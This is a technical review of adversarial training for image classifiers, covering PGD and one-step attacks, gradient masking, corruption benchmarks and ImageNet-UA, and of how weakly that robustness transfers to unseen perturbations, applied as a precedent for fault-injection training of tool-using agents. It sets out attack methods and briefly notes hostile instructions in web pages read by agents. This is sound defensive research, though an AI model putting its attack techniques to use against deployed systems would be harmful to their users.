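# Adversarial training's limited transfer to unseen perturbations, as a precedent for training robust agents

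## How adversarial training and agent robustness training work

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm searches for small changes to each input that would make the model err, and the model then trains on the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A decade of work has shown fairly clearly that these classifiers generally resist the kind of change they trained on better than other kinds, sometimes much better.

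Developers now use a related method on language-model agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reading what they return. Tools break, and web pages can contain noise or hostile instructions, so some developers deliberately add these problems to the training tasks. They also want the agent to handle problems they did not anticipate, and the classifier results are the obvious precedent to consult.

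In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs from 100 categories against changes that could alter every pixel value, but each only by a limited amount. They scored it on a scale where 100 is the best accuracy achieved by training against the test attack itself. The classifier scored 88.1 on the kind of change it had trained on and 41.9 on changes with a limit on their overall size, which can be concentrated in a few pixels. It averaged 31.8 on six other kinds, including synthetic fog and snow. A network without adversarial training averaged 14.0 on those six, so the training did transfer, but only to a limited extent.

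Suppose developers train an AI travel agent on tasks in which the flight-search tool sometimes times out. The agent learns to wait and call the tool again, and it passes every test that includes timeouts. Later, the tool responds promptly but returns fares for the wrong date. Nothing in the response looks like an error, so the agent doesn't retry and books the wrong flight.

### Perturbation families

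A perturbation is a change to what a model receives that should not defeat a competent system, such as pixel noise or a failed tool call. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. Without those limits, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) write the limits as a set of allowed changes. Such a set, produced by one rule, is a perturbation family.

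The most studied families of perturbations differ only in how they measure size. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An L-infinity limit caps the largest single change. At the usual limit of 8/255, all 3,072 values may move at once, each by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of the changes, and attacks under it tend to alter a few values drastically.

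These sets overlap, but none of the usual ones contains the others. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5 that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10. Conversely, a perturbation within that L2 limit can change a single value by half its range, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. A network can therefore be robust to every perturbation in one set after training on very little of the other.

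Rotations and translations form another family of perturbations. Sliding a picture sideways changes many pixel values by a lot but leaves its content alone. Shifts of up to three pixels horizontally and vertically give 49 possible positions. Perturbation families for agents are less clearly defined. All transient server errors might form one family and all replies in the wrong format another, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a timeout is from a wrong price.

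### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss low on average over the training data, where the loss is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

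Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture drawn from the data D, y for its correct label, δ for a perturbation and S for the chosen family of perturbations. The inner maximum is an attack that finds the change in S that most increases the network's loss on that picture. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss stays low at the true maximum, no change in S fools the network on that picture, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S.

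In practice the attack can only approximate the maximum. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. It computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value, then moves every value by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

This assumes that the slope at the starting point holds to the edge of the family. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, avoids that assumption by taking small steps, measuring the slope again before each one, and moving the picture back whenever it leaves S. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, from a random starting point. They then did an ordinary weight update on the attacked pictures and ran the next round of attacks against the updated network.

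To test how close PGD gets to the real worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points, far apart from one another, but with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. They could not rule out an isolated point with much higher loss that no restart had reached.

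### Three meanings of "unseen"

An "unseen" attack on a defended model can mean different things. The attack algorithm may be new but use the same family of perturbations as in training. The perturbation may be of a familiar kind but larger than any in training. Or it may come from a different family, as in the fog and snow tests.

Early defences trained on one-step attacks were vulnerable to new algorithms from the same family of attacks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues tested an Inception v3 image classifier, trained on a one-step attack, against two slight variations of that attack with the same size limit. One added a small random move before the single step, and the other took two steps. The percentages below are error rates, and without any attack both networks misclassified 22.0% of pictures.

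| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, as in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random move, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The adversarially trained network appears to resist the attack it was trained on almost completely. Against variations of that attack, it still does better than an ordinary network but loses most of its apparent protection, even though the variations belong to the same family of attacks.

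Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which a model's gradient stops being useful to an attack, so the model looks robust when it isn't. A one-step attack depends on the network's own gradient, so training can lower the loss in two ways. It can make the network resist every change in the family, which is hard, or it can distort the loss surface close to each training image so that the gradient there points the wrong way and the attack is weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that the one-step attack attained 19% of the worst-case loss against the ordinary network and only 7% against the defended one. The defended network's gradients were larger on average, so its loss surface was sharply curved rather than flat. Starting with a random move makes the attack work because the gradient is then measured outside the distorted region.

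Adding the random move to training does not solve the problem. A handwritten-digit network trained on the random-start attack scored above 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. One-step training works better when the perturbation limit is small, because the loss over a short distance is often close to linear and one step finds nearly what many steps would. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset than CIFAR-10. At a limit of 8/255, a one-step method with added noise reached 22.68% accuracy under attack, compared with 23.78% for ten-step PGD training. At 32/255, the one-step method fell to 0.00% and PGD training fell to 4.13%.

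Gradient masking was also common in defences other than adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and found that seven depended on hidden or broken gradients. Their new attacks beat six of the seven completely and the other in part. They also listed warning signs, including one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, attacks made on another network that beat attacks with full access to the target, and attacks that sometimes fail even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

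The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues passed these checks. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47%, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their hardest attack. Tramèr and Boneh later found masking in digit classifiers that used multi-step training on several families at once. Within a single family, the method has largely held up, in that stronger attacks have not reduced its accuracy to zero, whereas they did so for many rival defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathers the results of 186 defended networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every entry. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the 8/255 L-infinity limit classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 93.6%, about six points below that of the best undefended model. *Contract And Conquer*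 (2026) still credits adversarial training with the strongest robustness among defences that rest on experiment instead of proof.

Less surprisingly, adversarially trained networks also fail against larger perturbations. *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, a 2020 paper on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, tests a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network against a 100-step attack. The network's accuracy is 63.53% when the attack can change each pixel by up to 5 out of 255, 36.69% at 10, 7.01% at 20 and 0.22% at 50. Mądry and colleagues found a sharper drop on handwritten digits, just past the perturbation size used in training. Some of this decline is unavoidable. As they point out, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could identify it. But at 20 out of 255, most people would still recognise the object.

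Adversarial training gives partial protection against new perturbation families, and how much varies from case to case. Athalye and colleagues described L-infinity training as having limited robustness under other measures of perturbation size. In Kang and colleagues' tests, however, an adversarially trained network more than doubled the ordinary network's average score on six families it was not trained on. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) is therefore too strong when it states without qualification that adversarial training does not transfer across threat models (a threat model is, roughly, a perturbation family plus what the attacker knows).

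Claims of good transfer also need checking. Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit classifier, trained only on L-infinity changes, stayed fairly accurate under large L2 changes. Tramèr and Boneh later showed that digit classifiers trained this way mask their gradients against attacks that use other types of change. The L2 result came from a gradient attack, so it may at least partly reflect a weak test.

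### Training agents on faults

An agent works in a loop. The language model reads the task and a description of the available tools, then writes a tool call. Software outside the model runs the call and appends the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes either another call or a final answer. The full record of a run is called a trajectory. Something can go wrong at any result, and the damage can build up because later calls depend on earlier results.

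In fault injection, developers intercept a tool's true result and replace it with an error message, a delay or a wrong value, then let the run continue. Agent robustness training is any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on tasks that contain noise, attacks or faults like these.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good transcripts. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, show how developers can make these in bulk. They started from existing trajectories in ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, and injected failures from a published list of seven error classes. They cut each trajectory off at the point of failure and had a stronger model, GPT-5, write a continuation with a sensible recovery: retry, reformat the request, switch to another tool, or stop and admit that the task cannot go on. This gave more than 50,000 trajectories. The training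 loss has two parts,

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting the text of successful trajectories. The second term covers only the passages that follow a recovery marker, and λ sets how much extra weight these passages get. Training on what a competent agent did after a timeout teaches the model to write similar text.

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task itself, without example transcripts, in an environment that injects faults. A checker scores the outcome, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write down the right recovery, but the agent can only learn from recoveries it sometimes finds by chance.

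Both methods usually minimise an average. If P is the developers' mixture of faults, f a fault drawn from it and t a task, the objective looks like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\left[L(\theta, t, f)\right]$$

Mądry and colleagues' objective takes a maximum over S, whereas this one takes a second average, over P. Domain randomisation in robotics similarly trains a controller in simulations whose physical properties vary at random. Suppose 90% of the injected faults are timeouts and 10% are wrong values, and an agent completes 95% of tasks with timeouts but only 10% of tasks with wrong values. Its average is 86.5%, but an adversary who chooses the fault could reduce its completion rate to 10%. The average objective weights wrong values by their share of P and gives no weight to faults outside P.

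Kang and colleagues compared random versions of their fog, snow and other distortions with versions optimised by an attack. The random versions barely affected classifiers, while the optimised ones caused confident mistakes. The optimised snowflakes were even fainter than the random ones. Likewise, an agent that handles randomly sampled faults has passed an easier test than it would face with faults chosen to make it fail.

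Averaging over a fixed mixture does have one advantage. An injected timeout is equally severe whatever the agent's weights are, so training cannot lower the loss by weakening the fault, as it did with one-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues used the same principle in their remedy, which took some of the training perturbations from other networks that were already trained. With one of their architectures, the worst error on attacks transferred from unfamiliar networks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, although attacks with full access to the network still worked. But if every injected timeout has the same wording, an agent may take a different shortcut, learning the wording and little about timeouts.

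### Transfer share

Studies of classifiers and agents report accuracies, error rates and task completions on tests of very unequal difficulty, so their raw numbers are not directly comparable. To help compare them, we define the transfer share as the gain on a family of perturbations left out of training, divided by the gain on that family when it is included in training.

$$\text{transfer share} = \frac{a_{\text{held-out}} - a_{\text{base}}}{a_{\text{trained}} - a_{\text{base}}}$$

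All three values are success rates on the same family. The base value is measured on a model without robustness training, the held-out value on a model whose robustness training excluded this family, and the trained value on a model whose robustness training included it.

In an invented example, an agent without robustness training completes 40% of tasks when a tool returns malformed data. It completes 52% of those tasks after training on timeouts alone, and 70% after training on malformed data. The transfer share is (52 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 0.4, so training on timeouts produced two fifths of the improvement that direct training did. A share of 0 means that no improvement carried over, and a negative share means that training made performance on the held-out family worse, which does happen with classifiers.

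The score that Kang and colleagues use is similar to the transfer share. It also divides by what direct training achieves, but it does not subtract the baseline, so an ordinary network gets 14.0 rather than 0. Their network's L2 score is 41.9, compared with 17.2 for the ordinary network and 100 for direct training, which gives a transfer share of about 0.3.

The ratio is unreliable when direct training itself gains only two or three points, because the denominator is then so small that noise can change the result greatly. Calculating the ratio also requires a comparison model trained on the held-out family with similar data and effort. Without such a model, a study can report a gain but not a transfer share.

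## Image classifiers trained on random noise

Random noise in an image occurs without an attacker, so it resembles accidental tool failures more closely than adversarial perturbations do. Researchers use the term "common corruptions" for accidental image perturbations such as sensor noise, blur and fog. Each type is its own perturbation family. To train a classifier on one type, developers apply it at random strengths to some of the training images and keep the labels unchanged.

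### Two kinds of static

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and neural networks classify manipulated images. They grouped part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked a category, in 82,880 trials covering twelve manipulations. Three standard networks, none trained on the manipulations, roughly matched people on colour changes. People did better on all the other manipulations, by a large margin for noise, blur and rotation.

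Geirhos and colleagues then trained 50-layer networks from scratch, each on a single corruption. Each network easily beat people on the corruption it had trained on. Two of the corruptions were uniform noise, which adds a random amount, within fixed bounds, to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Both look like static to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

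More variety in training barely helped. Two more networks were each trained on eight manipulations at once, with one of the two noises left out. They did well on all eight but got only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, where a network trained only on that noise scored above 70%. An ordinary network was near chance on both noises, so the transfer share is about 0.1. Training from scratch probably doesn't explain the failure, because *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier version of the study, reported the same result in preliminary tests of existing networks fine-tuned on uniform noise.

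### Milder noise transfers further

Two years later, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reported a much more encouraging result. The researchers tested on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test pictures at five severities each. The corruptions are grouped into noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression. Rusak and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the pictures. Its accuracy on the blur, weather, and digital groups rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

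The strength of the noise mattered a lot. The best single strength reached 47.1%, while a mixture of weaker ones reached 45.2%. Rusak and colleagues also trained a second network to generate the pixel-by-pixel noise that most confused the classifier. Training against that noise gave 47.7%, only slightly better on these groups than well-tuned random noise.

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far more severe noise. Geirhos and colleagues cut the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, and their strongest salt-and-pepper setting replaced 95% of the pixels. So little of the photograph remains at that level that a network may have to learn the statistics of one particular noise to recognize anything.

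Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) reported results that fit this explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They tested on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with similar corruptions. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper noise, from 54% to 83%. They did not report a network trained on impulse noise alone, but even if such training raised accuracy to the ordinary network's 96% on clean pictures, the transfer share would be about 0.7.

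Yin and colleagues also repeated the leave-one-out design, training on every available corruption except the one in the test. The resulting networks were more accurate than the ordinary network on the omitted corruption in 12 of 13 cases, and accuracy on impulse noise reached 90%. Severity is the most likely reason these results differ from those of Geirhos and colleagues, but this is not certain, because the training set still contained two other kinds of noise and the two studies used different pictures and networks.

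### Warps, occlusions and attacks

Other accidental perturbations besides noise are also worth training on. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) compared six types: elastic deformation (a slight warp, like a change of viewing angle), occlusion by a dark shape, a wave distortion, Gaussian noise, reduced colour saturation and blur. They adjusted each one, and an adversarial attack, until it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 percentage points. This makes the tests comparable, which matching them by pixel change would not. In the follow-up, *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021), the mean squared pixel change that caused the same 10-point drop on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.02 for the attack to about 603 for the wave.

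Across six datasets in the follow-up, training on elastic deformation or occlusion recovered some of the lost accuracy on most corruptions the networks had not trained on. The main exception was Gaussian noise, where training on elastic deformation failed to help on three datasets. Training on several corruptions together also worked fairly well. A CIFAR-10 network trained on elastic deformation, occlusion, Gaussian noise and saturation was tested on two corruptions it had not seen, and it lost 5.1 points of accuracy instead of 10 on wave distortion, and 3.6 points on blur.

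Gaussian noise was the least useful of the six in the 2020 experiments. This seems to conflict with Rusak and colleagues' results, but they tuned the noise strength for the best result, whereas Gulshad and colleagues fixed it by the 10-point rule.

Adversarial training did worse on datasets with fine distinctions, such as one of 200 bird species, where Gulshad and Smeulders found that it lowered accuracy on unfamiliar corruptions. On two of these datasets, the 10-point loss nearly doubled for elastic deformation and occlusion, and nearly tripled for the wave and Gaussian noise. Adversarial training helped against every corruption on STL-10, which has ten broad categories, and against some on CIFAR-10.

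Rusak and colleagues likewise found that an adversarially trained ImageNet network had 32.0% accuracy on non-noise corruptions, compared with 42.3% for a normally trained one. Much of this loss reflects a weaker classifier overall, because adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images from 75.2% to 60.5%.

Gulshad and colleagues report that training on natural perturbations also improved accuracy under adversarial attack. But they had weakened the attack until it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only 10 points, and a full-strength attack would be a much harder test.

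### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues offer one explanation of which corruptions training on noise helps with. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns carry broad shapes and shading, and high-frequency patterns carry edges and fine texture. Most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it is strongest relative to the photograph at high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies.

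On this account, a network trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. It then resists other high-frequency corruptions but becomes more vulnerable to fog and contrast changes, which disturb those patterns. Adversarial training has a similar effect. The table shows Yin and colleagues' accuracy results on CIFAR-10-C, and the average covers all 15 corruptions.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
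|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 69% | 86% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

AutoAugment is a varied mixture of image transformations that its developers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because those appear in the test, and it still gave the best average. Training on Gaussian noise also improved the average, despite a 25-point loss on contrast.

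To check the mechanism, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed total size in chosen frequency bands. When the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. At high frequencies, the ordinary network made more errors than the other two.

The account predicts less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies is not enough to prepare a network for it. Yin and colleagues trained on a "fog noise" with the same average strength at each frequency as real fog, and accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much accuracy, but can't do the same with low frequencies, which hold most of an image's content. *Improving robustness against common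 corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes at low frequencies destroy the normal statistics of a photograph.

*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding single-frequency wave patterns during training greatly reduced a CIFAR-10 network's errors across the whole frequency range. But the test used the same kind of wave pattern, so the result mainly shows robustness to a type of perturbation the network was trained on.

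### The similarity account

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked instead at how closely training transformations resemble the test corruption. In one small experiment, they trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures overlaid with altered copies of themselves. Shifted copies made the networks more robust to motion blur, but recoloured copies did not. None of the networks had trained on motion blur, but a stack of shifted copies looks like blur. Leaving a named corruption out of training is therefore a weak guarantee that a network has not trained on anything similar.

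To measure resemblance, they ran pictures through an ordinary classifier before and after a transformation and averaged the change in its last hidden layer. This gives each transformation *t* a vector of features, f(t). They then sampled a set *A* of transformations from the training scheme and took the distance from the corruption's average features to the nearest one:

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

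Here *c* stands for a random instance of the corruption. The formula measures distance to the nearest sample because networks need only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it. Across 512 training schemes, the distance correlated well with error (rank correlation above 0.6) for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but it clearly failed for brightness.

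If similarity explains success on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their severity so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both sets. Every method they tested did worse on the new set. The table gives each method's reduction in error, in percentage points, relative to ordinary training.

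| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions | Portion kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Generated noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

AugMix blends several randomly transformed copies of a picture, DeepAugment distorts pictures using another network's internal features, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps more than half of its gain on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. This suggests that training on a broad mixture of transformations carries over better than training on noise alone, perhaps because the mixture is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. These fractions are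 not transfer shares, because nobody trained directly on the new corruptions.

The averages again don't show how much results varied between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on one new corruption, a single-frequency wave, by 31 points, but on another, a pattern of dark sparkles, by only about 2. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) still cites Mintun and colleagues for the concern about overfitting to a benchmark.

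### From synthetic corruptions to real photographs

All of these tests alter existing pictures with software. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examines whether robustness to such changes helps with unmodified photographs from a different source. The study evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. One test with unmodified photographs was ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of the ImageNet test set on which every network loses accuracy.

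A network that is better on the original test set is nearly always better on the new one, so a raw improvement says little about robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the ordinary networks, predicting accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the original. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\right)$$

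Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Networks that did very well on corrupted images often gained nothing on ImageNetV2's new photographs.

Results were better on other natural tests. On ImageNet-R, which shows objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, DeepAugment with AugMix exceeded its predicted accuracy by 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network exceeded its prediction by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks exceeded their predicted accuracy by 6.7 points on average in one dataset, but they were usually less accurate than ordinary networks. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the results could be mixed because synthetic training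 helps when the real shift resembles the synthetic one.

Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on a billion Instagram images beat the prediction by 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection fell 0.2 points short. Mintun and colleagues also tested a network pretrained on Instagram images, and its error rose only from 38.1% on ImageNet-C to 39.2% on their dissimilar corruptions. Error fell from 44.5% to 41.1% for a small vision transformer, another network that did not rely mainly on added corruptions.

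These networks are small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for newer pretrained models. Very large photo collections also probably contain plenty of fog, blur and camera noise, so a model trained on them could score well on those corruptions without having transferred robustness to an unseen type of corruption.

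## ImageNet-UA: defended networks tested on unfamiliar attacks

Kang and colleagues built the ImageNet-UA benchmark in 2019. It uses optimised attacks instead of random corruptions, and measures how well adversarial training on one family of attacks protects a network against other families. The network described earlier, which averaged 31.8 on six unfamiliar attacks, was one of 48 in the study, and several others did much better.

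Kang and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Three of their eight attacks limit the size of the pixel changes, measured by the L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm. Elastic warps the picture smoothly, and JPEG alters its compressed form instead of its pixels. Fog and Snow add simulated weather, and Gabor covers the picture with striped noise. Each attack uses the network's gradient to adjust whatever controls the distortion, such as the intensity of the snowflakes.

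Most training attacks took 10 steps and the test attacks took 200. Each test attack tried to make the network choose one randomly selected wrong category. That is easier to resist than an attack that succeeds with any wrong answer, so the accuracies probably overstate the networks' robustness somewhat. Repeating part of the study with new random seeds, or with 50 test steps, changed the results little.

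### How the score works

The scores quoted earlier compare a network's accuracy with the accuracy achieved by training directly on the test attack. To calculate them, Kang and colleagues first trained networks against each attack at a range of sizes. For each test size, they recorded the best accuracy any of these networks reached, called the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). For L-infinity attacks, ATA falls from 84.6% at size 1 to 12.9% at size 32, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

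The score of a network M against an attack A is its Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, or UAR. It adds up the network's accuracies at six sizes and divides by the sum of the best accuracies at those sizes:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

For L-infinity attacks, the six best accuracies add up to 362.8, so an ordinary network's UAR of 7.3 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 4%, and a UAR of 88.1 to about 53%. Even against the attack family it was trained on, a network usually scores below 100, because a network trained at one size is rarely the best at all six.

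Dividing one sum by another keeps the hardest attack sizes from distorting the score. At the largest JPEG size, the best trained network gets only 1.1% of pictures right. If the score averaged six separate ratios, a network with 1% accuracy at that size would be rated almost perfectly robust there.

The mUAR is the mean UAR over the L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor attacks. It leaves out L-infinity and L2 because developers usually train on them.

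### Why the range of sizes matters

One network, trained on L2 changes of up to 9,600, seems well defended against small Elastic warps but does badly against large ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that its robustness does not transfer from L2 to Elastic. A tester who tried only small warps would have reported good transfer. The group had already argued for testing a wide range of perturbation sizes in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which covered 32 attacks of five types.

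Small perturbations barely lower a trained network's accuracy, and very large ones make every network fail, so neither is much use for comparing networks. At the smallest Elastic size in the benchmark, the best accuracy is 85.9%, less than a point below an ordinary network's accuracy on clean pictures. Kang and colleagues therefore set the smallest size where a trained network does nearly as well as on clean pictures, and the largest where its accuracy drops below 25% or the pictures start to confuse people. Between these limits, they chose six sizes per attack whose best accuracies resembled those for L-infinity.

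The match is only rough. At the largest Fog size the best trained network still gets 64.7%.

### Harder training, less transfer

The table shows selected results. The L-infinity and L2 columns give UAR scores, and the number after each training family is the largest perturbation used in training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
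| L-infinity, 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Every defended network beat the ordinary one on unfamiliar attacks. Even the mildest L-infinity training more than doubled the mUAR, and it lowered clean accuracy by half a point. With a score of 100 representing direct training, as in the earlier calculation, the average transfer share is about 0.33 for L-infinity training at size 4 and 0.43 for L2 training at size 2,400.

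Up to size 4, harder L-infinity training improved both the network's score against L-infinity attacks and its mUAR. Beyond size 8 the two diverged. At size 32 the L-infinity score was 16 points higher than at size 4, but the transfer share had fallen to about 0.21. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had fitted L-infinity distortions at the expense of everything else. A developer who tested only on L-infinity attacks would choose size 16. That test would show only an improvement over size 4, but the network would lose nearly five points of mUAR and nine of clean accuracy.

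The lower clean accuracy of networks trained at large attack sizes can't fully explain the decline in mUAR, because the L2 network trained at size 4,800 has lower clean accuracy than any L-infinity network in the table and still has an mUAR of 50.5. The decline therefore depends on the attack family used in training. For L2, mUAR levelled off over the sizes in the table, and adding L-infinity attacks to the L2 training raised its peak by only 0.2 points.

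L2 training also had a built-in advantage on part of the test. Each image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Changing all of them by 8 gives an L2 distance of about 3,100, so the L2 family of size 4,800 contains the L-infinity families of sizes 1 to 8. The L2 network's score of 80.4 on L-infinity therefore comes largely from perturbations that its training covered. This problem also affects the mUAR, but less. No colour value can change by more than 255, so a perturbation with L1 size r has an L2 size of at most √(255r). By that formula, the two smallest of the six L1 test sizes fall inside the L2 family of size 2,400.

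Some training methods that use no attacks also helped. AugMix, the blend of random transformations described earlier, raised a network's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Pretraining on about a billion images raised another network's mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. Neither matched even the mildest adversarial training in the table.

### What the 2023 revision changed

The 2023 revision by Kang and colleagues, which lists Maximilian Kaufmann as its new first author, replaced most of the benchmark. It uses all 1,000 ImageNet categories and offers nineteen attacks, eight of which form the core test. Four of these, JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor, remain from the earlier version. The four new ones are Wood, which overlays rings like wood grain; Glitch, which shifts colour channels in horizontal bars; Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons; and Pixel, which makes the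 picture blocky. The revision also removed L1 and moved Fog to the optional set.

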